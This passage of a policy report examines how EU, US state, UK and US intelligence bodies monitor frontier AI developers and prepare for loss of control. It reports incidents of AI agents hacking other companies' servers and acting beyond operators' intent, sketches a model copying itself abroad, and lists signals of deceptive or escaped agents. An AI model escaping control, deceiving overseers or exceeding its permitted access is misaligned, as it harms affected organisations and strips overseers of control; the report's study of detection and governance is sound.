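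The Code of Practice partly makes up for the exclusions. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life, including development before release, and to protect unreleased weights from theft. The Code also lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities signatories should consider as a source of risk.

The Office receives little of this early. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has reached, or will reach, the Act's computing threshold, and signatories also send their general safety framework. Their report on each model is normally not due until they put it on the market. The Office may examine these documents and ask for more, but it has no fixed deadline for doing so.

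### Three American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has the most explicit rules on internal use. Companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they secure unreleased weights and manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of these internal risks, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose.

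The emergency office, which usually handles wildfires and earthquakes, keeps the summaries confidential. The law requires it to review the incident reports that developers send, but an official could lawfully file the summaries unread. Because the developer writes both the assessment and the summary, even an official who read the summary carefully would know only what the company had decided to include.

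Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident. Loss of control counts as one only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer counts only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke deception and the behaviour shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An agent that breaks into another company's servers without hurting anyone can easily fall outside both definitions.

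New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and follows California's law closely. Developers will have only 72 hours to report an incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. When she signed the law in December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul said the office would assess large developers and publish annual reports. If it does, New York will have an official body that regularly checks on these companies.

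Fist and colleagues conclude that neither law requires companies to disclose anything specific to automated AI research. Neither would have required OpenAI to disclose that a model it used internally had reached the open internet and hacked other companies. But they think California's whistleblower protection could cover an employee who reasonably believed that automated research was creating a catastrophic danger.

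The Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028. Developers will have to undergo these audits whether or not anything has gone wrong. An annual audit may still be slow for monitoring models used inside companies. At the pace METR estimated, Anthropic made about as much progress in the year to October 2026 as it would have made in two years at its earlier rate.

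### What the Institute for Progress proposes

Fist and colleagues want companies to publish much more about automated research, including how much computing power goes to experiments designed by AI, how often people review AI's work, and how far internal models are ahead of public ones. METR sought similar information when it went to Anthropic. But the paper recommends that companies share this information voluntarily, through industry bodies and under pressure from employees.

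It reserves legal duties for how companies manage risk, what incidents they have, and the documents that describe how their models should behave. Three bills in Congress already contain some of these duties:

- The FRONTIER Act would require developers to send the Commerce Department periodic confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use, and to report critical incidents within 72 hours.
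- The AI Incident Reporting Act would require a report when an internal model, "when unprompted", shows that it can materially speed up AI research.
- The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect employees who report dangers to the public or violations of the law.

The word "unprompted" could exclude most of what happened at Anthropic, where engineers delegate work to the models. A model that doubled the speed of research at its developers' request might never trigger a report.

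Another of the paper's proposals would do more to improve access. Under it, the US testing centre, then called CAISI, would place staff inside frontier companies, where they could learn about major research projects and internal use of models. If companies had to admit them, officials would no longer have to wait for a developer to write a report or plan a release.

### Trade secrets, leaks and cost

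Companies object first that the information is valuable to competitors. Fist and colleagues answer that most frontier developers probably know the general technical facts already, and that the public interest in how far each company has automated its research outweighs commercial sensitivity. They would still allow secrecy for some breakthroughs, particularly those that foreign rivals lack. Anthropic objects on safety as well as commercial grounds, because a detailed account of how to accelerate AI research could help others do it. This is a good reason not to publish everything METR saw, but a weaker reason to refuse a public body confidential access.

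White mentioned in her letter to Byrne that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a legal speed limit on AI that improves itself. An official enforcing such a limit would need evidence much like the material Anthropic withheld.

Confidential access creates a risk of leaks. An office that held the research secrets of several AI companies would attract foreign spies, and a committee of MPs is not set up to guard such material. Inspectors could reduce this risk by reading the most sensitive files on the company's premises and taking away only their conclusions. METR worked in much this way, but here the law would limit what the company could redact.

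Assessing the models that companies use internally is fairly inexpensive. METR's assessment took its staff roughly half a person-year. IFP estimates that a technical expert at CAISI costs about $350,000 a year in total, so a similar assessment would cost the government about $185,000 in staff time, before computing and overheads. Developers would also have to prepare data and release employees for interviews. That would be a small burden for Anthropic but a heavier one for a start-up, which is a good argument for limiting the main duties to large companies, as California and New York do.

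## The UK's national risk assessment

The National Risk Register, the Cabinet Office's list of possible emergencies, is the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment. Officials compile both documents by collecting judgments from other departments and ranking them. The latest edition of the register, *National Risk Register 2026*, came out on 14 July 2026.

AI appears in the UK's national risk assessment mainly as a long-term trend that makes other emergencies worse. The science department keeps a separate register of AI risks that includes loss of control, but no minister has publicly named anyone to take charge if control is lost.

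### How a risk gets its score

Each risk has an owner, usually the department that deals with the subject every day. The owner describes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", meaning the worst version of the event, excluding highly unlikely variations. In the current pandemic scenario, up to half the population falls ill.

The owner then scores the scenario for likelihood and impact. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023), impact covers seven kinds of harm, including deaths and injuries, the loss of essential services and economic damage. For accidents and natural hazards, departments estimate likelihood from data, models and expert analysis. For attacks, they weigh the attackers' intent and capability against the vulnerability of the targets. Outside experts challenge the results, and officials plot every risk on one chart.

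Likelihood means the chance that a scenario happens at least once within a set period. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines a score of 1 as a chance below 0.2%, a score of 2 as 0.2% to 1%, and the top score of 5 as more than 25%. The 2026 register contains 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios, including a national power cut, which has a low likelihood and a catastrophic impact.

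### The two cut-offs

Critics say that this method screens out the risks that advanced AI poses. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) says that the assessment excludes emerging risks that are more than two years away or have a likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year. Both cut-offs come from the government's rules, but the two-year limit no longer applies to accidents.

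According to an undated government paper that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published, a risk had to have a credible possibility of occurring within two years to enter the assessment. This generally meant evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance in the next year. An attack could instead qualify if there was credible evidence that someone had the intent and capability to carry it out and that the UK was vulnerable. The paper misprints the 1 in 100,000 threshold as 0.00001% (1 in 10 million) instead of 0.001%.

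The Cabinet Office's *About the National Risk Register* explains that officials later extended the period for non-malicious risks to five years, because they could assess these with confidence over a longer time. They kept the two-year period for attacks because that threat changes faster. The 2023 account of the method does not mention the 1 in 100,000 floor, so officials may have dropped it.

Even if the floor is still in use, it is very low. A chance of 1 in 100,000 a year comes to about 0.005% over five years, one fortieth of the upper limit of the lowest likelihood band. Mengesha and colleagues point out that some forecasts put the probability of AI catastrophes well above the floor. The assessment's time horizon is more likely than the floor to exclude such a risk.

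### A disaster that begins in year three

Suppose experts agree that an AI disaster can't happen in the next two years but has a 1% chance of happening in the ten years after that. Over those ten years, the chance averages about 0.1% a year, or 1 in 1,000, which is a hundred times the floor. Officials would still have left the disaster out under the old rules, because it has no chance of happening within two years.

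Under the current rules, the period assessed depends on whether anybody intends the harm. For a terrorist attack, the assessment still covers only two years, so it excludes an attack if the danger begins in year three. For an accident, such as an AI agent escaping its developer's control, years three, four and five now count too. At 0.1% a year, the probability over those three years is about 0.3%, which gives a likelihood score of 2. If the danger begins in year six, the assessment excludes the accident as well, even though it is just as likely in each year from then on.

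Officials revise the classified assessment on a rolling basis, so they could add the disaster as it came closer. Waiting would leave less time to prepare, which matters little if the response is a telephone call but a great deal if the government must first pass a law or train specialists.

The example also assumes, generously, that experts agree, but Mengesha and colleagues note that their timelines for AI differ by orders of magnitude. Under the older rules, officials could set a risk aside because they had "not enough evidence to be able to assess it". This evidence test is probably a bigger obstacle to including loss of control than either number, because a disputed forecast can fail it however high the forecast is.

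### AI as a chronic risk

The government divides risks into acute and chronic. An acute risk is a distinct event that needs an emergency response, such as a flood or a terrorist attack. A chronic risk gradually weakens the economy, security or way of life. The government classes AI as a chronic risk, along with climate change and antimicrobial resistance.

In 2023, officials removed chronic risks from the register to make it easier for emergency planners to use. At the time, the Cabinet Office acknowledged that advances in AI had implications "spanning chronic and acute risks". The UK government's separate *Chronic Risks Analysis*, first published in July 2025, covers 26 chronic risks. It gives no likelihood scores, on the grounds that probability estimates work less well for such risks. Instead, it draws on workshops about possible futures and maps how each risk could worsen others.

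The chapter on AI covers biased decisions, disinformation, fraud, cyberattacks, AI-designed biological weapons, job losses and an international arms race. It includes bias even though Peter Kyle had removed it from AISI's focus five months earlier. A separate chapter covers the power of the largest technology companies, including the possibility that they will threaten to leave unless governments give them low taxes and lighter regulation. The AI chapter warns that progress could outpace safety measures, but it doesn't discuss AI systems escaping human control. The analysis describes the risks at one point in time, and the government promised only to produce a new one before the end of the current Parliament.

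AI still affects the register indirectly. At every update, the owner of an acute risk must show how chronic risks, including AI, change it. The department responsible for a cyberattack scenario must therefore consider that AI makes attacks faster and easier. The 2026 edition also added two risks to data infrastructure and one called "digital resilience failure", which draws on the global IT outage of July 2024. A fault in a widely used AI service could plausibly come under one of these new risks.

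This works reasonably well for misuse, where AI strengthens an attacker whom somebody is already watching, but less well for loss of control, where the AI system itself is the source of the danger. Owners can adjust only existing entries, and the government's guide does not include loss of control among either the new risks or the most significant ones.

The events of summer 2026 make the chronic label harder to defend. In *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament on 7 September that AI agents had taken "consequential actions beyond what their operators intended". He cited incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had reported. None came close to a national emergency, but they were distinct events. Gradual erosion is a poor description of an agent breaking into another company's computers. The register predates his statement by eight weeks and also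 predates the measures in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), so the next edition may treat AI differently.

### Who would take charge

In February 2026, Dan Jarvis, then a Cabinet Office minister, was asked in a written question whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios. In his reply, *Artificial Intelligence*, Jarvis (2026) did not promise that it would. He said that the government treated AI as a chronic risk and that the science department's own AI risk register included loss of control. The government has therefore not overlooked the danger, but Jarvis did not mention any likelihood, impact score or emergency plan.

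A second question was about how departments coordinated their preparations for loss of control. Narayan (2026) answered on 5 March, in *Artificial Intelligence*, by citing AISI's research and its funding of alignment projects. Both may help prevent a crisis, but neither coordinates departments during one.

Responsibility for weapons risks is clearer. Narayan explained in an answer of 14 January, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that four departments, including the Home Office and the Ministry of Defence, manage chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and define the thresholds for harm. The science department doesn't set thresholds for dangerous AI capabilities in areas that other departments are responsible for.

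Loss of control has no such established lead department. Suppose an unreleased model copies itself from a British laboratory to rented servers in three countries. The science department knows the developer, the National Cyber Security Centre knows how to trace an intrusion, and the Foreign Office would have to contact the other governments. Under the UK's usual system, the department with day-to-day responsibility leads. That is presumably the science department, but Narayan described its responsibility for AI as promoting "responsible AI innovation and uptake". The government has assigned monitoring in this case but has not publicly assigned responsibility for the response.

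The House of Lords Library records that Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, raised the possibility of autonomous AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control" in his annual threat update in October 2025. He called this a potential future risk and said he was choosing his words carefully because of the danger of hype. MI5 may have done more work on it in secret.

The House of Lords National Resilience Committee has since called for clearer leadership on emergencies in general. Its *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026) recommends a Cabinet minister responsible only for resilience, supported by a senior official. That minister could at least decide in advance which department would lead in the example above.

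### The case for ranking risks

Ministers have limited money and have to choose between, say, flood defences and vaccine stockpiles. To choose sensibly, they need some estimate of how likely and how bad each emergency is. Rough scores on a common scale let them compare a cyberattack with a heatwave, and give outside experts something specific to dispute.

A list that included every imaginable catastrophe would be of little use to a county emergency planner. Speculative risks could also crowd out familiar ones, because people pay attention to vivid stories even when they are improbable. Mengesha and colleagues report that 12 of the 15 scenarios behind a US list of emergency capabilities involved terrorism, which skewed the list towards terrorism at the expense of other threats. Terrorism was not a speculative risk, but a set of scenarios that focused as heavily on rogue AI could distort planning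 in a similar way.

The government also argues that it doesn't need to foresee every cause of an emergency. It picks a representative range of emergencies and prepares for the consequences they share, such as mass casualties or the loss of electricity. For example, a hospital needs a working generator during a power cut, whether a storm or an AI agent caused it.

This is the best argument for leaving loss of control off the list, but it is limited because the generator that keeps the hospital running does nothing to stop the agent, which may go on to attack the water supply. Someone would still have to find the agent and shut it down, and preparing for power cuts would not teach them how. Under the older rules, the assessment scored only single events, not scenarios in which many risks occur at once.

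### What happened with influenza

The COVID-19 pandemic tested the idea of preparing for shared consequences. Pandemic influenza topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, according to Mengesha and colleagues, so officials had ranked the danger of a pandemic correctly. But they based their worst-case scenario on an influenza-like illness and assumed that a plan for influenza would largely work for other airborne diseases. They did not anticipate how readily people without symptoms would spread COVID-19, and a plan that relies on isolating people who feel ill will miss those carriers.

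Mengesha and colleagues put too much weight on one cause when they say that this oversight made the response ineffective. Better scenarios would not have provided more hospital beds, and in his foreword to the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, the minister Pat McFadden also blamed years of underinvestment in public services and a failure to address inequality.

The government has since widened its planning. *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), a Cabinet Office progress report published with the July register, says officials now take account of all five routes by which a disease can spread. The register includes an unknown "disease X", with a likelihood of 5% to 25%.

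The pandemic precedent suggests that adding an entry for loss of control would achieve little if it described only one detailed scenario. Officials might prepare for an AI agent that steals money and then face one that quietly sabotages safety research. The comparison is imperfect because planners could learn from many past pandemics but have only a few small loss-of-control incidents to study. This is a reason to consider a wider variety of scenarios.

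### Scenarios without probabilities

The government already has a set of AI scenarios, though it wrote them for policymakers in general and not for emergency planners. A month before the register appeared, the Government Office for Science published five possible futures in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), with help from AISI and the science department. In "Slow Burn", progress slows and AI causes less disruption than people expected. In "Take-Off", AI outperforms human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and systems that don't behave as intended pose severe risks.

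The scenarios combine six uncertainties, including whether AI will remain controllable. The advisers gave no likelihoods. In their view, nobody can resolve this kind of uncertainty by collecting more data or calculating probabilities. They also assumed that the UK government would do nothing to change the outcome, so that departments could test different policies against each future.

In writing about the period to 2030, the advisers listed AI systems "operating outside human control" among the risks that could cause significant harm even without dramatic improvements in capability. That period falls within the register's five-year horizon for accidents, so by the government's own account, loss of control is not too distant for the register. The chronic label and the difficulty of estimating a likelihood better explain how the government treats it.

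The scenarios come with no assigned work. Departments are encouraged to consider what each future would mean for them, but they can choose not to.

### Planning by capability

An alternative is to start with the capabilities the government would need. The Cabinet Office does something like this in the National Capabilities Assessment, an internal review of how well the government could respond to emergencies. The 2026 review covered 23 capabilities. For the first time, a dedicated team red-teamed (challenged) the findings, with support from the Government Office for Science.

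However, the review measures these capabilities against the worst-case scenarios that officials already use for planning. If none of these scenarios involves loss of control, the review can't show whether the government could shut down an escaped model. Mengesha and colleagues therefore propose adding a varied set of AI scenarios. They tried the idea in summer 2026 through the AI Governance Taskforce, a programme at Arcadia Impact.

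Their method has three steps:

1. They wrote scenarios in four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological threats and AI-assisted cyberattacks. Within each class, they chose for variety instead of likelihood by combining three features that could each go one of two ways. For cyberattacks, one feature was whether somebody intended the harm.
2. They listed 65 government capabilities, each consisting of an action and a target, such as containing a model already in use. For each scenario, raters judged whether a capability would help, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They then scored its effectiveness and its side effects from 1 to 3.
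3. They ranked the capabilities under different strategies. One strategy favours whatever helps in the most scenarios without backfiring, and another favours whatever the very worst cases require.

The team found that existing institutions could do some of the work in biological and cyber crises, but were much less ready for loss of control or concentration of power. A government would have to prepare nearly all the rated capabilities in advance. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities had no substitute, so the response could fail if just one were missing.

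These numbers are very weak evidence. The team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did the rating itself. A full exercise would take 1,820 ratings to cover every combination of capability and scenario once. The team calls its results "underpowered" and offers them mainly to illustrate the method. No state has ever had to contain an escaped frontier model, so any score for how well a state could do so is a guess. The raters also assumed a generally competent government rather than auditing the British one.

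The contrast between the classes is still plausible even without the scores. Britain has public health laboratories and a cybersecurity agency, both with long experience of real emergencies, but nothing comparable for loss of control. The raters presumably knew this before they began, so their scores may only reflect that knowledge.

Mengesha and colleagues' most practical recommendation from the pilot is that governments should now name a lead institution for each class of AI crisis, and check that officials know whom to call at the AI companies, their suppliers and allied regulators. This would be sensible even if every score in the pilot were wrong. The researchers cite work by Chatham House, a London think tank, which found that governments had built such networks during the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack and the COVID-19 pandemic, instead of beforehand.

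The Cabinet Office is reviewing how it compiles the classified assessment, including how to consider multiple risk scenarios. It plans to introduce the changes from 2027.

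## US intelligence agencies and American AI developers

US law directs intelligence agencies to watch foreign governments, groups and individuals, and restricts what they may collect about Americans, including American companies. These restrictions cover Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the American companies that develop the most capable AI models.

In 2026 President Trump gave intelligence officials a much larger role in AI policy. The NSA now evaluates how well AI models can hack, and the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, leads the White House's AI task force. Neither change gave the agencies a right to see what AI developers do internally.

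### The foreign-threat mandate

Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981 and later presidents amended, sets out the duties of the intelligence agencies. It defines foreign intelligence as information about the capabilities, intentions or activities of foreign governments, organisations and people, or of international terrorists. Its definition of a "US person" includes any corporation formed in the US, unless a foreign government directs and controls it.

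An agency may collect only certain kinds of information about a US person, and only under procedures the attorney general has approved. The permitted kinds include foreign intelligence, public information, and information the person has agreed to provide. Agencies other than the FBI may not collect foreign intelligence inside the country to learn about Americans' domestic activities.

Surveillance law further limits what the agencies can collect on American developers. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the NSA collect foreigners' communications without a warrant for each target. Clayton told senators in written answers that it covers only non-US persons outside the US (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, *Post-Hearing Questions for the Record for Walter Clayton*, 2026). The Bulwark's *American Intelligence Is in Crisis. Where's Congress?* reported in mid-2026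 that Trump was holding up the section's renewal over an unrelated voter-ID bill. The protection for American companies doesn't depend on that renewal, because the executive order and older parts of the Act also provide it.

Suppose a laboratory in Shanghai and another in San Francisco are each using a model to design its successor. The NSA is allowed to read the Shanghai researchers' emails but not to target the San Francisco laboratory. If a Shanghai researcher writes to a colleague in San Francisco, the NSA might collect that message too, but its analysts can search for the American's name only under procedures that a special court has approved. The president could therefore receive a detailed briefing on the Chinese project and know little about the American one beyond what the laboratory has made public.

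The FBI is a partial exception, because it is both an intelligence agency and a police force. It can investigate an American developer it suspects of a crime, or foreign spies trying to steal a model's weights. But a company doesn't necessarily commit a crime by building a dangerous model or losing control of one during a test.

These limits exist for good reason. In the 1970s, congressional investigators found that the agencies had spied on civil rights leaders, anti-war protesters and other Americans who posed no foreign threat. The limits also protect AI companies, although nobody designed them for that purpose.

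### The Annual Threat Assessments

Every year the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) publishes the agencies' joint view of the main threats to the US. The *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2025) concentrated on the most serious threats "primarily during the next year", an even shorter period than the two to five years in the UK's assessment.

ODNI arranged the 2025 edition by perpetrator. Of its eight main headings, three cover drug traffickers, Islamist terrorists and other criminals, four cover China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and the last covers cooperation among those countries. AI appears as something that rivals want. According to Dawn's *China poses top military, cyber threat to US*, the agencies judged that China was seeking to displace the US as the top AI power by 2030. Even a serious accident at an American laboratory would not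 fit under any of the eight headings, because it would have no foreign perpetrator.

The next edition, ODNI (2026), came out on March 18, 2026. It begins with threats to the homeland and organizes the rest by threat and region. *ODNI Releases 2026 Threat Assessment* (Wang, 2026) lists "technological challenges" as one of the assessment's three broad categories, with AI and quantum computing as the critical emerging technologies. A chapter on technology could in principle include a danger that no foreign government intends.

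US intelligence agencies still emphasize competition between countries. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) found that AI was much more prominent in the agencies' new report than in the previous two editions, mainly for its use in combat and its economic importance. The agencies named China as the most capable competitor. A few weeks later, officials in Washington held emergency meetings over Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic.

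Senators also tend to ask the agencies about foreign threats. They sent Clayton two written questions about AI, but nobody asked him who would warn the president about an American model. One question was whether China and other adversaries were stirring up American opposition to data centres, and the other was about a bill to make the agencies share their analysis of how adversaries use advanced AI. Clayton agreed to monitor foreign propaganda and promised to help keep adversaries from using AI against the US.

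### The loss of the forecasting unit

The National Intelligence Council, which brings together the agencies' senior analysts, used to have a unit for longer forecasts, the Strategic Futures Group. Every four years the group wrote *Global Trends*, a public forecast covering up to two decades. Clayton's predecessor, Tulsi Gabbard, abolished the group in August 2025 as part of a plan to shrink ODNI. Her office accused the group of pursuing a political agenda in a draft of its next report.

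Senator Michael Bennet asked Clayton to bring the group back, pointing out that it had studied technology, demographics and economics. He also described the whole council as depleted. Clayton, who was still awaiting confirmation, promised only to review the council and monitor ODNI's effectiveness.

A forecasting group would have had no better access to AI companies than other analysts have. But public information is enough for much of its work, such as estimating what happens to the labour market or the balance of power if AI research speeds up. The annual assessment is a poor substitute for such forecasting because it has a short horizon.

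### An intelligence director in charge of AI policy

Clayton, who leads the Super Intelligence Force, is a lawyer who ran the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in Trump's first term and later served as a federal prosecutor. He now leads the intelligence agencies as well as discussions of domestic technology and economic policy (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*).

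This is an unusual use of the office, which Congress created after the attacks of September 11, 2001 to make the agencies work together. According to Just Security, the office settled into a more modest role as a coordinator and broker, and its influence depends heavily on the president's confidence.

According to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026), the task force includes the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, and the head of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Andrew Ferguson. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, and its stated purpose is to keep America ahead in AI and protect Americans' interests. Because it is a policy committee, chairing it gives Clayton's agencies no new authority to collect information. Ferguson may be the more useful member for getting information from AI developers, because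 the FTC can order companies to answer questions about their business.

Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may let AI companies set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. He knows this model from the SEC, which oversees a body that American stockbrokers use to police themselves. That body can fine or expel its members, and the SEC can overrule it. An AI version without similar powers would add little to the auditors the companies have already promised to hire.

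### Does this close the gap?

Part of the case for involving the intelligence agencies is their skill. The NSA knows from its own operations which attacks work against well-defended computers, and it can test a model against methods that a civilian body may not be cleared to see. The director of national intelligence can bring a warning straight to the president and is well placed to combine foreign and domestic information, for example to judge whether a Chinese laboratory's sudden progress came from a stolen American model.

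Some people in the security industry welcomed the June order. In SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* (2026), Robert Costello of the technology company Merlin Group argued that early access lets officials find problems before they cause damage. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight* was more cautious, calling the order a good start but saying that more robust policy was needed.

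The arrangement still depends on consent. Under Executive Order 12333, an agency may collect information that a US person agrees to provide, so the existing rules allow a voluntary review, but a compulsory one would need another legal basis. Collin Hogue-Spears of the security company Black Duck told SecureWorld that voluntary review is "the legal ceiling" without a new law. This may slightly understate the government's current powers, since the Biden administration used the Defense Production Act to demand information about frontier models, though demanding information is a smaller step than forcing a company to hand over a model.

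The agencies' capacity is also in doubt. *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (Brennan Center, 2026) reports that the administration cut the staff of CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency that helps run the review, by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. The NSA avoided deep cuts but lost leaders in what the Brennan Center calls a politically motivated purge. The order allows 30 days for a review, down from 90 in an earlier draft, and officials and developers could easily spend that long disagreeing about how serious a single flaw is.

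The 2026 changes therefore narrow the gap only for hacking, and only when the developer takes part. No published text assigns the agencies to monitor American companies for loss of control or a sudden acceleration in their research.

### The civil-liberties objection

Merve Hickok, who leads research at the Center for AI and Digital Policy, thinks the job has gone to the wrong agency. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026), she objects that the order requires no unclassified report to Congress and gives Congress's auditors no role. She contrasts this with drug approval and car safety regulation, where officials work from published criteria and keep records that a court or a journalist can eventually examine. She also dislikes the NSA's influence over which outside organisations get the strongest models early.

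The NSA could keep its test questions secret and still publish how many models it has reviewed, how many passed the threshold and how long each review took. Congress would then at least know whether companies were using the scheme.

Hickok also cited reports that the administration had asked CAISI, the civilian testing centre, to stop publishing its assessments of models. The centre has since published an assessment of a Chinese model, GLM-5.2. If the restriction applies mainly to American models, the public will learn more about the dangers of foreign AI than about those of the systems most Americans use.

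Another objection is that the intelligence agencies use AI themselves. Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, questioned in June 2026 testimony whether the agencies were meeting their duties on transparency and civil liberties as they adopted AI so quickly (*Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D*, 2026). Patel argues that language models erode the rules that protect Americans whose messages the NSA picks up while watching foreigners (*AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, 2026).

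The current rules apply when an analyst searches the collected messages for a particular American. A model that summarised thousands of messages might reveal the same facts without anyone typing a name. An agency that wants such a tool has reason to stay on good terms with the company that makes it, which could affect how strictly it judges the company's next model. The NSA is also part of the Defense Department, which punished Anthropic in February for refusing to let its model be used for domestic mass surveillance. The critics have not shown that the NSA has misused a review, and the reviews are too new and secret for outsiders to know whether it has.

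Clayton's successors will inherit his role, so his personal reputation doesn't resolve the concern. In June 2026, before Clayton took office, Trump made Bill Pulte, a housing finance official, acting director. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, said the country did "not need a weaponized" intelligence director, according to Lawfare. An official with Pulte's job and Clayton's task force could put considerable pressure on a company that had displeased the president.

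Giving the NSA a right to inspect American companies would improve its access but greatly strengthen this objection. A civilian body with legal powers could avoid the conflict and ask the NSA to run classified tests when needed. The Brennan Center wants Congress to create an independent authority along these lines.

### The cryptography disclosure

An event in late 2026 tested the agencies' ability to learn about dangers from American companies. OpenAI and Anthropic found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret, and told the government. In early December, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause this research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026).

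The companies replied on December 5 in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), but did not announce a pause. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

The NSA exists to make and break codes, so no AI risk is closer to its traditional work than this one. Yet it was the companies that warned the government. The review in the June order would not reliably have produced a warning, because it covers models awaiting release and these results came from research inside the companies. Participation in the order's clearinghouse for software flaws is also voluntary.

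The episode was arguably a success, since the companies reported a serious discovery and the NSA understood its importance. But both companies work closely with the government and had signed the White House Accord two months earlier. A start-up with no such ties might publish a similar result to win attention, or keep it secret and sell it. Outsiders also can't tell whether OpenAI and Anthropic reported everything they found.

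Officials also depended on a company's warning in June. According to the Brennan Center, a tip from another company apparently prompted the Commerce Department's order against Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The department used its power over exports, so the government has some means to respond once it knows of a danger, but it has difficulty learning of dangers in the first place.

The NSA's two roles, protecting American communications and breaking into foreign ones, also complicate its advice. The agency may want to keep a weakness secret to exploit it. A pause could protect the public while engineers replace vulnerable systems, but it could also preserve an advantage for American spies. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, argues for careful disclosure but against slowing the research. In her view, nobody can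 assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

### Looking for loss of control in public sources

The agencies face fewer restrictions on public information, which some researchers think could reveal an AI system that has escaped human control. In June 2026 Bollinger and colleagues proposed looking for such systems using the methods of open-source investigators, who work from material like social media posts, internet records and company filings.

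They consider two kinds of case. In the first, an agent escapes from its developer and gathers money and computing power for itself. In the second, an institution deploys an agent legitimately, but the agent goes beyond what its operators intended. They recommend concentrating on the second for now, because AI systems already have the abilities it requires. Operators may also cause part of the problem, since they tend to check an agent's work less and less when they find it useful.

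The proposal lists 12 signals and rates how feasible each is to collect and how much it would help. Six of them show the range:

| Signal | Feasibility | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts in which users report manipulative or disobedient AI | High | High |
| An agent does far more than its task requires | High | High |
| Traffic to the companies that run AI models | Medium | High |
| Plausible explanations that hide what an agent is doing | Medium | High |
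| Unexpected connections, or copies on other servers | Low, but high with regulatory access | High |
| Activity at an inhuman pace | Medium | Low |

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, already uses the first method. Its Loss of Control Observatory searches publicly shared conversations for deception and scheming. Bollinger and colleagues report that the observatory has documented hundreds of incidents, but a member of the think tank advised them throughout, so they are not wholly independent judges of it. Users are more likely to post strange conversations than ordinary ones, so the number of transcripts is a poor guide to how often models misbehave.

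The interviewed experts had most confidence in monitoring internet traffic. An agent that relies on a frontier model has to send requests to one of the few cloud companies that run such models. Unexplained traffic from, say, a hospital's server to one of these companies could reveal an agent that nobody at the hospital knew about. The NSA is the agency best equipped for this work because it specialises in intercepting and analysing communications. But it is also the agency that surveillance law restricts most, since several of the largest cloud companies and many of their customers are American.

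Bollinger and colleagues propose giving the task to a new international body with members in several countries, independent of any one government and of the AI companies. Charitable funds could pay for it at first, and safety institutes would help it obtain confidential data. This would avoid the objections to the NSA. But a charity has no power to demand a cloud company's records, and an institute that sees a model with the developer's consent may not be allowed to share what it learns.

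The proposal has other weaknesses, several of which it acknowledges. Public sources can't be used to detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence, and they reveal less when people run agents on their own computers. The proposal's methods also hadn't been tested on a real case of loss of control, because its authors knew of no confirmed one in June. The hacking incidents that companies disclosed that summer now offer some material for a test, though none was a catastrophe.

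The method would probably work worst inside the leading developers. A company that runs an unreleased model on its own servers sends no requests to an outside provider, and its employees don't post their conversations with the model online. An outside investigator might see nothing until the model reached another organisation's computers, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face.

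## Chatbots under online safety, consumer and medical law

When a chatbot harms its user, responsibility falls to regulators of online services, medical products and consumer markets, if it falls to anyone. Most of their laws predate chatbots, so two products that run on the same model can face different rules because one searches the web or because its maker advertises it as a treatment.

### Three categories in the Online Safety Act

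The UK Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in October 2023, nearly a year after ChatGPT came out, but wrote it mainly for social media and search engines. The communications regulator, Ofcom, enforces it. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) lists the three kinds of service that the Act covers:

- user-to-user services, where people can share messages, images or other material with one another
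- search services, which search more than one website or database
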